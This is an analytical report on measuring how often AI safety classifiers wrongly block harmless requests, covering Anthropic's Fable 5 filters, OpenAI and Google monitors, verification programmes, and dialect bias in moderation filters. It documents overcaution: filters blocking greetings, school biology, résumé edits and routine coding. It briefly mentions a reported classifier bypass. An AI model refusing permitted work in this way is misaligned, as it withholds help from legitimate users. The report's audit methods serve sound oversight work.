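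Sharma and colleagues' own tests suggest that something like this happens. The classifiers that raised refusals on general traffic by 0.38 percentage points blocked 3.4% of 1,000 chemistry chats, on top of the 3.6% that the model refused by itself. The researchers used a prompt to select these chats from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The prompt covered whether a chat was about chemistry but not whether it was harmful, so a few of the blocks may have been correct.

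Exam questions leave less doubt about whether a flagged request was harmless. The same classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier's limited grasp of advanced chemistry. They found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same detection rate. The errors mainly affect expert chemists, who have the least use for the textbook-level answers that the classifiers usually allow.

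### Labelled traffic, test sets and appeals

The most direct way to measure a false positive rate is to have people judge real exchanges. Sampling from flagged exchanges takes far fewer labels than sampling from all traffic, because at a refusal rate of 0.05%, a random sample of 5,000 queries would contain only two or three flags. If reviewers find that 180 of 200 flagged exchanges are harmless, precision is about 10%, and the false positive rate is about 90% of the refusal rate, or 0.045%, with a margin of error of about 0.002 percentage points either way. A few hundred labels would therefore be enough to convert Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate into a false positive rate and to estimate precision, but neither of its two papers reports such a review.

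Human labels have their own biases. Reviewers see the text but usually don't know the person's purpose, and a nurse and a poisoner can type the same question about ricin. If the input classifier stopped the request, reviewers also have to imagine the answer. They may be more likely to agree with a flag they know about, so a careful audit mixes in unflagged exchanges and hides which are which. The auditor also has to tell reviewers whether to judge by the company's policy or by actual harm.

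Privacy rules also limit which conversations can be sampled. For the forecasts in its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI used only conversations from ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and left out any with images or audio. That is reasonable, but hospitals and companies with confidential work may well be among those who opt out. A review of the same sample would then miss their false positives. It would also miss those of users who quit the product after too many blocks.

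Automated judges can label far more text than people can. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two judge models from different families and found that they agreed closely on how often systems refused harmless requests, but much less on whether an answer to a harmful request had helped. Automated judges may therefore be good enough to count refusals once people have established which requests are harmless.

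Labeling mistakes alone can produce an alarming score. GPT-5.5 scored a weak 0.868 out of 1 on a test for hateful content. When OpenAI investigated, it traced the score to requests to translate offensive text, which did not break its policies.

An outside auditor can't see traffic and usually has to rely on test sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Many such sets exist. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) uses five in its evaluation (XSTest, FalseReject, EvoRefuse, PHTest and OKTest) and takes training material from a sixth, OR-Bench. These prompts produce far more errors than ordinary traffic would, which gives the auditor more to study but also makes the measured error rate much higher than what an average user experiences.

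These sets can also understate errors. A model that reacts to the word "kill" may refuse a question about killing weeds, but a classifier for biological weapons is unlikely to block it, so a good score on general prompts doesn't show that the classifier will allow a virologist's harmless questions. Developers also tune their systems on public sets. Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds partly so that false positives on OR-Bench would rise by no more than 5%, so a later test on OR-Bench would mostly confirm that they had met their own target.

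A small test set also cannot confirm that a classifier rarely flags harmless prompts. If the classifier flags none of n harmless prompts, its true flag rate on such prompts could still be as high as about 3/n. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so a classifier that flags none of them could still have a true rate of up to about 1.2%. To show that the rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.05%, an auditor would need about 6,000 harmless prompts with none flagged.

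The measured refusal rate also depends on how the test counts refusals. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of each answer with a list of stock refusals and counts a close match as a refusal, whatever the rest of the answer contains. On 913 of the harder OR-Bench prompts, this gave refusal rates of 1.33% for one model and 1.86% for another, a difference of about five prompts. The method takes little compute and is repeatable for a model that refuses in words. It would fail on a deployment stack like Anthropic's, whose API can return a blocked response with no text, because there would be nothing to match. It would also miss a fallback, because the substitute model answers the request.

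Tests also differ in how they score partial answers. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) counts a partial refusal as an error on XSTest, but on FalseReject it gives full credit for a safe answer that complies only in part. The same cautious reply could therefore fail one test and pass the other. The XSTest score also combines 250 harmless prompts with 200 harmful ones, so a system that refuses 50 harmless prompts gets the same score as one that answers 50 harmful ones, even though the first needs to refuse less and the second more.

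A model can refuse few requests and still refuse the wrong ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on biology prompts of different risk levels and scores them with *Youden's J*, the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. A perfect system scores 1, and one that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0. Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model and scored close to 0. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and separated the risk levels better. Auditors should ask for both shares, since J alone doesn't show how often a system refuses harmless requests.

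Unlike the other methods, user appeals include the affected person's own account of what they wanted. A blogger at bede.im, for example, reported a refusal to explain a *k*-mer, a kind of error that a general test set could easily miss. But appeals are a poor measure of how often classifiers make mistakes, because people have to notice the block, believe that complaining will help and find the time. Those whose requests quietly went to a weaker model may have nothing to appeal against, and customers of another company's app may not know which firm's classifier stopped them. If 500 blocks lead to 20 appeals and reviewers uphold 18, then at least 18 blocks were wrong, but the error rate among the 480 blocks that nobody appealed is unknown.

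OpenAI lets people in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, easily retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Counting retries would show how often users still wanted an answer, and would probably capture far more of these cases than a complaints form. But attackers can retry too, so not every retry would indicate a false positive.

### What OpenAI, Google and open guard models report

OpenAI's monitoring for GPT-5.6 resembles Anthropic's cascade. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a second model that reasons about the safety policy decides whether to block. For the two larger models, probes on the activations can also pause an answer while a separate check runs. The answer resumes if the check finds nothing wrong, so a false alarm at that stage delays the user.

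For this monitoring system, OpenAI publishes *recall*, the share of harmful test cases that it flags, which is 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. The system card gives neither a false positive rate nor precision, and recall means little without one of them, since a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. OpenAI says that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and that this can cause friction for harmless users, which an auditor would want to see quantified.

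The card does report over-refusal for the model alone. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided needless refusal on 98.9% of harmless biology prompts, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5 and 69.6% for GPT-5.4. Users may not get the benefit of this improvement, because the monitor also restricts some legitimate work, such as help with a failing experiment on a respiratory virus. If a developer made the model more willing to answer and the monitor stricter at the same time, a score for the model alone would show only the first change.

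With open guard models, which anyone can download and run, the company that installs the filter partly decides the error rate. Qwen3Guard, for example, can label a prompt "unsafe" or "controversial". *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* treats either label as a flag, but a product that blocked only "unsafe" prompts would stop fewer harmless requests with the same weights. The makers of these models don't see most of the traffic that passes through them, so published figures tend to come from test sets. The harmless cases in the tests by Sabadin and colleagues were designed to be difficult, so the error rates on them aren't comparable with a rate on ordinary traffic.

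How often a classifier appears to stop harmless requests can depend heavily on the prompts used to test it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) tested classifiers meant to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They used ordinary coding prompts and also harmless security questions, such as how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax worked. Their preferred probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of the ordinary prompts and 6.7% of the security questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they asked to judge the same prompts, wrongly flagged 0.3% and 14.1%. Someone who tested only on ordinary prompts would therefore have chosen Flash, even though it wrongly flagged about twice as many of the security questions.

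Prompt length made an even bigger difference for some designs. One probe that the researchers trained on short prompts flagged about 1% of short harmless prompts and 82% of very long ones, which consisted mainly of code. The researchers did not choose that probe. Programmers now routinely give models whole codebases, and a test set of one-line questions would not have exposed the problem.

In their overall score, Kramár and colleagues weight a false alarm on an ordinary prompt 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security question, and they openly accept occasional errors of the latter kind. This keeps the filter from interrupting most users, which is a reasonable aim for a product with a huge audience. The researchers also left the security questions out of the data they used to set the filter's threshold.

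## Finding which subjects and professions are blocked

The launch filters on Claude Fable 5 stopped almost every biology question, yet Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reported that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Both can be true because few sessions involve biology.

The overall rate is an average of the rates for each subject, weighted by how common the subject is. If s is a subject's share of all sessions and r is the share of those sessions that the filters interrupt, then

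overall rate = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃ + …

The table uses invented numbers that fit both of Anthropic's statements.

| Subject | Sessions | Interrupted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| Cybersecurity | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Everything else | 9,500 | 38 | 0.4% |
| Total | 10,000 | 423 | 4.2% |

The same calculation can estimate how often one person would be affected. A microbiologist who spends 80% of her sessions on biology and the rest on everyday tasks would lose Fable 5 in about 76% of her sessions, a schoolteacher with 30% biology in about 29%, and an accountant in 0.4%. All three rates are far from the 4.2% average.

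Anthropic published its figure on launch day, so the figure presumably reflects use by early testers, whose mix of subjects may differ from the public's. The average can also fall because the filters drive people away. Suppose the users behind two thirds of the biology sessions in the table get tired of being switched and move to another model. The filters then interrupt 233 of the remaining 9,800 sessions, or 2.4%, although they work as before. An auditor should therefore ask for both the rate and the number of sessions in each subject, tracked over time.

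Blocking is harder to measure by profession than by subject because a company can see what a request is about but often doesn't know the user's job. The company could still report block rates by type of customer, such as hospitals, universities and software firms. Outsiders have to start from individual complaints or run their own tests.

### What one complaint can show

On launch day, Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5's filter had fired on the word "hello". He wrote that the first message of essentially every session on his account triggered a switch to Opus 4.8, even when he had opened no files and used no tools. His report is issue 66657 in the public bug tracker for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Claburn (2026) quotes it in The Register article *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable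 5 refusing innocuous prompts*.

According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog post, this happened in six sessions in a row. Famulare concluded that the classifier was scoring the text that Claude Code attaches to every request, including its system prompt and descriptions of the available tools. That is plausible, since Fable 5's classifiers process all of the model's input. But if the attached text were the same for every user, Claude Code would have switched models for everyone, so something particular to his account or setup probably contributed, perhaps the tools he had connected. Removing the attached text piece by piece would be a good way to find the cause.

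Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, posted on X that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. The post, as Claburn quotes it, doesn't include the full request, so readers can't tell whether the word alone triggered the flag. Issue 66655 is about a refusal to help edit an application security architect's résumé. Issue 67062 is a request for Anthropic to allow Fable 5 for laboratory management systems that involve no research. Programmers who write booking software for laboratories may not think of their work as biology, so auditors could easily overlook them.

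Reports like these show that a filter can fire in a particular situation, but not how often it does. A report that other people can reproduce is also a useful test case. Claburn asked Anthropic to quantify the refusals and got no immediate answer, though a spokesperson later acknowledged that the safeguards were too stringent.

Similar complaints had followed the release of Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which credits The Register's coverage, reports that users blamed an updated usage-policy classifier for a surge in false positives. In one such complaint, *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a user on the code editor Cursor's forum reported getting an error citing Anthropic's usage policy after asking for changes as small as switching a setting from true to false, or for the text "Hello, world!"

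The error became more frequent even when the user repeated the same prompt. This suggests that the trigger was in the surrounding conversation or files, as it may have been for Famulare. The post lists the model as "claude-opus-4-5 (opus 4.7)", which could mean either of two models, so an auditor would have to determine which one the user had before counting the complaint against Opus 4.7.

### A test in three bands

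Anyone with access to a model can look for patterns like these by sending it harmless questions in three *bands*: subjects far from anything sensitive, ordinary material close to a sensitive subject (such as school biology), and the subjects the filter is supposed to watch. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned report of an independent test, describes a small run of this kind. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a collection of academic exam questions, and sent each to Fable 5 in a fresh Claude Code session with an instruction to reply with only a letter.

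| Band | Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | School mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| Adjacent | High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Adjacent | College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| Adjacent | College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Expected to flag | Virology | 11 of 15 |
| Expected to flag | Computer security | 0 of 15 |

The questions blocked on Fable 5 included one about natural selection in giraffes and another about how long the body takes to rebuild an energy store after hard exercise. The blocks appeared as usage-policy errors, so they came from a filter rather than the model. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

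These results are strong evidence that the filter blocked a lot of ordinary coursework. For comparison, the chemical-weapons classifiers Anthropic tested in 2025 flagged only 1.5% of MMLU's chemistry questions. The mathematics questions went through the same tool without being blocked, so the text Claude Code attaches was not enough on its own to trigger the filter in this setup, though it may have pushed some borderline questions over the threshold.

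The tester's most striking claim, that the filter blocked high-school biology more often than virology, is less certain. With 15 questions, a measured rate of 73% is compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 92%. If the two subjects had the same true rate, samples this small would still produce a gap at least this wide about one time in ten. The filter blocked none of the questions in the harmless band, but the true rate there could still be as high as about 7%.

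The overall block rate of 36% (43 of 120 questions) depends on the choice of subjects. Four of the eight were in biology, chemistry or medicine. Eight subjects chosen at random from a university catalogue would probably give a much lower rate with the same filter. The write-up has no date and includes a warning that Anthropic can change the classifier at any time. The results fit the launch version, so the later revision has probably made them out of date.

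A tester who wants firmer results could work as follows.

1. Collect at least 100 questions for each subject, and assign them to bands before sending any. Note which part of the developer's published policy covers each question.
2. Add a bare greeting and send it several times. If it triggers the filter, the cause is in the account or the attached text.
3. Start a new conversation for every question, with memory, files and connected services switched off.
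4. Record which model answered. Claude Code logs a switch separately from the answer, as *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains.
5. Send the same questions to a second model from the same developer.
6. Write down the date, the model version and the access surface, and repeat the run after each announced change.

With 100 questions, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If the adjacent band scores about as high as the expected-to-flag band, the filter is probably responding to the subject rather than the risk. A score near zero in the expected-to-flag band can mean that no filter runs on that access surface, or that the filter flags tasks rather than knowledge, which may be why Fable 5 answered every computer security question.

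An auditor can't learn much from exam questions about which professions a filter blocks. That requires tasks from the job itself, such as working on a nurse's handover note, a security analyst's server log or the code for a laboratory's booking page. Practitioners are better able than the auditor to judge which of these tasks are routine.

### What the August revision changed

Anthropic retrained its biology classifier using rewritten rules that describe harmless uses in detail. Before releasing the new version in August, the company checked that the classifier would still generally trigger on harmful requests and dual-use research. Anthropic says that users should now see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about lab results or study biology, and that healthcare professionals will get more help with clinical tasks.

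The filter still covers virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Opus 5 now answers blocked queries in Fable 5's place. Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. On its help page, the company describes the filter as covering "a large fraction" of dual-use biology queries, so some presumably get through.

Anthropic has described the improvement in two ways. In August, it said the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. In September, when it launched Fable 5.1, it said the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure covers all biology-related fallbacks, including those on research questions, which the September figure leaves out.

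The difference matters for researchers. Suppose 90 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch were on everyday questions and 10 were on professional research, and that nothing changed for research. An 85% cut in all fallbacks would leave 15, 10 of them on research, so everyday users would see 94% fewer fallbacks while researchers would see no improvement. If the 85% cut applied only to everyday questions, about 24 fallbacks would remain and the total would fall by only 77%.

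Neither description gives the false positive rate that remains. If the launch filter blocked 80% of harmless medical questions, an 85% cut means it still blocks 12%, but if it blocked 20%, it now blocks only 3%. As a rough guide, the independent test found that 32 of 45 adjacent questions were blocked, or 71%, which an 85% cut would reduce to about 11%. Measuring the current rate by sending the same 120 questions again would take little work.

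Anthropic's billing rules give one clue about how often its filter wrongly blocks biology requests compared with other subjects. The company charges for biology requests that the filter stops before any answer appears, even when the filter is mistaken, but not for cybersecurity requests stopped at the same point. It says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that the categories it charges for had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. The filter therefore probably blocks legitimate cybersecurity requests more often than legitimate biology requests.

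### Coding and security requests

The filters affecting programmers became stricter before they became looser. On June 30, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new cybersecurity classifier that blocks a reported method of bypassing the old one. The company warned that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 already had a larger safety margin than any earlier Anthropic model.

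In July, Anthropic published a list of cybersecurity uses in four categories, from prohibited to benign. The benign category includes debugging, secure coding, log analysis and education, and Anthropic says blocks on these are likely to be false positives. Auditing is therefore easier here than in toxicology, because a blocked debugging request is probably a mistake by the company's own standard.

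The boundary is less clear for malware analysis. The July list classes reverse engineering of malware as benign. By October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* told security professionals that the classifiers on its generally available models may interrupt malware analysis. The two pages cover different sets of models, so the policy may have changed, or Anthropic may expect its classifiers to interrupt this work by mistake.

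In September, Anthropic reported a 60% cut in cybersecurity false positives for Fable 5.1, but that figure is ambiguous too. Elsewhere in the announcement, the company described it as about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session, which includes correct blocks. Allowing users to look for software vulnerabilities can reduce interventions without making the classifier more accurate. Fable 5.1 still redirects penetration testing (security staff attacking a system with its owner's permission) and writing *exploits* (code that takes advantage of a flaw).

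The 60% is relative to the previous safeguards on Fable 5, which Anthropic had tightened after launch, so some of it may only reverse that change. But Anthropic also reports in the model's safety documentation that the new filters produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, which supports a real improvement. The new filters are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) says that Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and directs organisations that need more to its verification programmes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the safety documentation, also says that the two models differ only in how permissive their safeguards are. The 85% and 60% figures are for earlier versions, so an auditor shouldn't apply them to Fable 5.2 without a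 new test.

### Who can get verified access

Vetting users can justify a looser filter under the same blocking threshold, because a vetted user's request is less likely to be harmful. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic product manager Dianne Penn told Axios that there was no clear timeline for a standard vetting programme (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). Anthropic had two such programmes by November.

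The Cyber Verification Program has three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Organisations that use the API or an enterprise plan can apply for any of them. Independent researchers can apply only for Defense Access and need a paid plan, which can be one of several ordinary subscriptions. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. It works with the US government to carry out an in-depth review of every organisation that applies for Specialized Access.

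The Life Sciences Verification Program has been slower to open. Anthropic had enrolled its first participants by late August, and IntuitionLabs described the programme as invite-only after the September launch of Fable 5.1. Life scientists can now apply, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says access is for vetted organisations. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls for its own biology programme. Individuals can get further in cybersecurity. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes enrolling in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and then applying to Anthropic's similar programme.

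How much a programme helps depends on how many harmless users get through each stage. Suppose that 60% of the specialists a filter blocks work for eligible organisations, that half of those apply, and that the company approves 90% of the applications. The programme helps 27% of the specialists and leaves 73% blocked. Ineligible people would make up 40% of the blocked specialists before the programme and 55% after it. The developer may also hear fewer complaints once large institutions have access, which would weaken the pressure to improve the general filter.

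The August revision was meant to let educational questions through, so it should have helped most students taking biology at school. A graduate student in virology still needs an institution that will apply and give her a seat. Anthropic also offers free subscriptions to scientists, but a principal investigator (the head of a research group) at an academic or nonprofit institution has to apply. When the offer began, the Opus limit on biology and chemistry researchers also covered these free seats, so they saved researchers money but did not remove the filter.

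Small organisations may be eligible but find the conditions hard to meet. Members of the cybersecurity programme with Defense Access have until December 15, 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, the long-lived passwords that much software uses to connect to a model. A two-person consultancy may not have the staff that a bank has for this work. The consultancy also needs separate approval to use its access on a client's systems, so a school or small clinic that relies on outside security help may not benefit from its contractor's approval. Using Mythos models also requires 30 days of data retention by default, which some laboratories with confidential data can't accept. Anthropic is preparing a system that keeps the data on the customer's own infrastructure, but only for eligible enterprise customers at first.

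Location can matter more than any of this. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the government to include others. For the cybersecurity programme, Anthropic considers a country's legal environment and the risks that someone could divert the technology or that a government could compel an organisation to hand over access. It must also be able to confirm what an organisation is and does, which is probably harder for a small institute with few public records.

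These are serious concerns, because a state weapons programme could work through an ordinary laboratory. But applicants can't change most of them. A virologist studying Lassa fever in Nigeria could not have used Mythos 5.1 through her own institute in September, however good its record, and Fable 5.1 would have sent most of her questions to Opus. To judge whether the programmes have since become fairer, an auditor would need the number of applications and approvals by country and by the type and size of institution.

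## Testing dialects, identity terms and languages

A filter can stop a harmless request because of its wording as well as its subject. Researchers have studied this most closely for African American English, a variety of English with its own regular grammar, also called African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Sabadin and colleagues describe two 2019 papers that documented the problem. Sap and colleagues found that features of the dialect correlated with "toxic" labels in widely used collections of tweets, and that models trained on those labels learned the same correlation. Tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled "offensive". Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five labelled collections and found racial bias in all five.

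Part of the problem comes from the people who label the training data. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. In a later study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, and a classifier trained on their labels would learn both mistakes.

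Ordinary accuracy tests can miss dialect bias completely. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 5% of harmless tweets in standard English as offensive, and 10% of harmless tweets in African American English. A classifier that reproduces their labels perfectly will wrongly flag harmless tweets in African American English twice as often. If the same annotators labelled the test set, the classifier will still get a perfect score.

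### Sending one request in two dialects

Paired prompts avoid most of this difficulty. The auditor writes the same request in two dialects and checks whether the filter treats them differently. A difference shows that the wording changed the decision, even if an annotator has misjudged the request.

1. Collect harmful and harmless prompts in standard English.
2. Rewrite each one in the dialect. Native speakers do this best, but a language model is much cheaper.
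3. Check that the meaning survived, by asking speakers or by translating the rewrite back and comparing it with the original.
4. Run both versions through the same filter at the same threshold.
5. Compare the false positive rates on the harmless prompts and the *true positive rates* (the share caught) on the harmful ones.
6. Test whether the differences could be due to chance.

*McNemar's test* is a standard choice for the last step. It ignores every pair in which both versions got the same decision. Let b be the number of pairs in which the filter flagged only the dialect version, and c the number in which it flagged only the standard version. If dialect made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

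(b − c)² / (b + c),

and chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty.

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 harmless pairs and finds that b is 30 and c is 10. The statistic is 400/40, or 10, so dialect very probably matters. If b were 210 and c were 190, the two false positive rates would still differ by 2 percentage points, but the statistic would be only 1. The filter's decisions would often differ within a pair, but there would be no clear evidence of bias against the dialect. When fewer than about 25 pairs differ, the exact coin-toss probability is safer than the formula.

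With thousands of pairs, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. An auditor who compares many filters will also find some "significant" differences by chance. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, for bias against African American English, and used a stricter cut-off to limit such chance findings.

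### An audit of image filters

The largest recent test of this kind, *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), concerns image generators. It used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless image requests from standard American English into each of five dialects, which gave 23,080 dialect prompts. It then ran the originals and the rewrites through three text filters: NSFW-T, a small open classifier from 2022; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation API. The table gives the percentage of prompts flagged.

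| Version | NSFW-T, harmless | NSFW-T, harmful | LatentGuard, harmful | OpenAI, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6 | 71.6 | 37.3 | 30.0 |
| African American Vernacular | 32.4 | 88.1 | 52.4 | 26.9 |
| Chicano | 43.8 | 76.1 | 45.2 | 28.2 |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 28.5 |
| Indian | 15.7 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Jamaican | 8.0 | 73.2 | 41.7 | 25.4 |

NSFW-T's false positive rate rose from 15.58% in standard English to 32.37% in AAVE and 43.75% in Chicano English, a variety influenced by Spanish. The rate was about the same in Indian English as in standard English, and about half as high in Jamaican English. The filter flagged 676 more harmless prompts in Chicano English than in standard English. McNemar's statistic for that difference is at least 320, however much the two sets of flags overlap, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

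The two big increases have different causes. Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is about 0.56 in both standard English and AAVE. NSFW-T therefore separated harmful from harmless prompts equally well in both but gave the AAVE prompts higher scores. A higher threshold for AAVE would correct this, if the product could identify which prompts were in AAVE. In Chicano English, J drops to 0.32 because the filter separated harmful from harmless prompts less well, and no change of threshold would restore that ability.

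LatentGuard caught more of the harmful prompts in four of the five dialects. "Unequal enforcement" is a better description of this than Kim and colleagues' term, "over-flagging", because the prompts were harmful, and an auditor shouldn't count these catches as false positives. LatentGuard did also produce more false positives in AAVE, where it flagged 8.1% of harmless prompts, up from 3.8%.

OpenAI's moderation API had the opposite problem, missing more harmful prompts in several dialects than in the standard language. It flagged only about 0.2% of harmless prompts in any version. It caught about 15% fewer harmful prompts in Jamaican English than in standard English, a drop of 4.6 percentage points. It also caught 24.1% of harmful prompts in Bavarian, compared with 31.9% in standard German, and 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic, compared with 27.7% in Modern Standard Arabic.

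Its low catch rate in standard English is less alarming given that the "harmful" prompts include 795 requests for logos, cartoon characters, political figures and political metaphors, which mostly fall outside the hate, violence and sexual content the service is meant to detect. The extra misses in dialect also don't harm dialect speakers the way false positives do. They mostly help anyone who wants a harmful image and is willing to rewrite the request, and they harm the people who see the image or appear in it.

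### Ruling out unfamiliar spelling

A filter might react to dialect only because the text looks unfamiliar. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts, adjusting the number until each misspelled prompt was as far from the original as its dialect version was. They measured this distance with CLIP, the program that converts prompts into numbers for the image generator. They then subtracted the effect of the typos from the effect of the dialect.

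Matched typos barely changed NSFW-T's false positive rate, lowering it by 0.12 points, whereas Chicano English raised it by 28.17 points. For OpenAI's API, however, unfamiliar spelling may explain over half of the drop in Jamaican English, where typos alone accounted for 2.79 of the 4.60 points lost, and over a third of the drop in AAVE, where they accounted for 1.16 of the 3.11 points lost.

The typo control has three weaknesses. Two texts that are equally far from the original by CLIP's measure may not be equally far for a filter built on a different model. Typos also damage the words that make a harmful prompt recognisable. One request for a "grotesque, fleshy monster" scored 0.77 on NSFW-T, and a version with both adjectives misspelled scored 0.13. Finally, typos can't separate the effect of dialect from that of casual writing. Some of the rewrites contain phrases like "and stuff", which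 people use in many kinds of English. A casual rewrite in standard English would have been a useful third version.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the bias came from the image generator. They gave the prompts to Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open generator, with no filter, and used the same random starting point for both prompts in a pair. Two image classifiers then scored the pictures for harmful content. No dialect moved the average score by more than 1.9 points, on a scale of 100 for one classifier and 500 for the other. Dialect therefore had little effect on how harmful the generator's pictures were, which points to the text-processing stage as the source of the bias.

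Results for two protective add-ons support this. PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety instruction to the encoded prompt, spoiled about 20% of harmless requests in standard English and between 40% and 50% in the five dialects. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the picture away from harmful content as it forms, spoiled under 1% in standard English and in every dialect. Kim and colleagues counted an image as spoiled if it matched the request much less well than the unprotected image did, so some of these cases may be poor pictures rather than censored ones. Indian English fared almost as badly as the other dialects under PromptGuard, although NSFW-T had treated it like standard English, so an auditor can't assume that a dialect which does well on one filter will do well on another.

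In a chat product, the main model may also respond to dialect, though not necessarily in the same way as the filter. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested two open models without separate filters. Stating that the user was Black raised refusals, but writing the instruction in AAVE or Singaporean English cut them to almost zero. If a filter blocks a dialect more often while the model refuses it less often, the two effects could cancel out in a test of the whole product.

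### Repairing the filter with balanced training

Kim and colleagues then trained new versions of the NSFW-T classifier on their own prompts. When they used only standard English, average accuracy was 95%, but accuracy was 68% for the worst-served group, where a group is one dialect's harmful or harmless prompts. The false positive rates for the dialects differed from the rate for standard English by 11.5 points on average. When they kept the training set the same size but gave each of the six varieties an equal share, this gap disappeared and accuracy for the worst-served group rose to 99.95%.

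Much less dialect data worked nearly as well. With 1% of the training prompts in dialect, or roughly 40 out of more than 4,000 by the sizes Kim and colleagues give, the average gap fell to 0.12 points. At 0.5%, the gap was 5.2 points. Showing the classifier the dialect prompts more often, so that each group was equally common in each training batch, cut this to 3.0. A more complex method that focuses on whichever group has the worst results cut it to 2.9. The simple method did about as well as the complex one, but results at 0.5% varied so much between training runs that none of these differences is reliable.

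This is encouraging, but the task was probably too easy. The harmless prompts were photo captions that GPT-5.4 had expanded into strings of keywords about lenses and lighting. The harmful prompts came from another collection, and the printed examples read more like ordinary sentences. A classifier could therefore learn to tell the two sets apart by format. Rewriting a keyword string in dialect often makes it more like a sentence, which may partly explain why the version trained only on standard English misfired. In real traffic, harmful and harmless requests often have the same format, so a repair might need many more than 40 examples.

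### What machine-made dialect can prove

No native speaker wrote or checked the dialect prompts. Instead, Kim and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them back into standard English and compared the results with the originals. An automated judge rated both equally harmful in 94.9% of pairs, and another found the same content in 98.5%. This is good evidence that the translations didn't change the subject, but the check can't detect a change that translating back reverses. In one pair, a skateboarder's "dynamic jump trick" became "a sick jump trick", and NSFW-T's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. Translating the prompt back would probably remove "sick", even if that word had caused some of the rise.

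In tests by Mire and colleagues, all 17 reward models preferred mainstream English to African American English when the text was machine-translated. On pairs written by people, six preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred the African American version and two showed no clear preference. The two datasets also differed in other ways, so translation may not fully explain the change. Still, a bias against machine-translated dialect may not appear when the dialect is written by people.

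The most dramatic figures in the image audit also come from its weakest filter, NSFW-T, which wrongly flags about one in six harmless photo requests even in standard English. A company with many paying customers would be unlikely to accept that error rate. Kim and colleagues could not test the filters inside commercial image generators such as Midjourney, and those filters may behave differently. The result for OpenAI's API is more relevant to current products, and it is smaller and in the opposite direction.

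### Words that name a group

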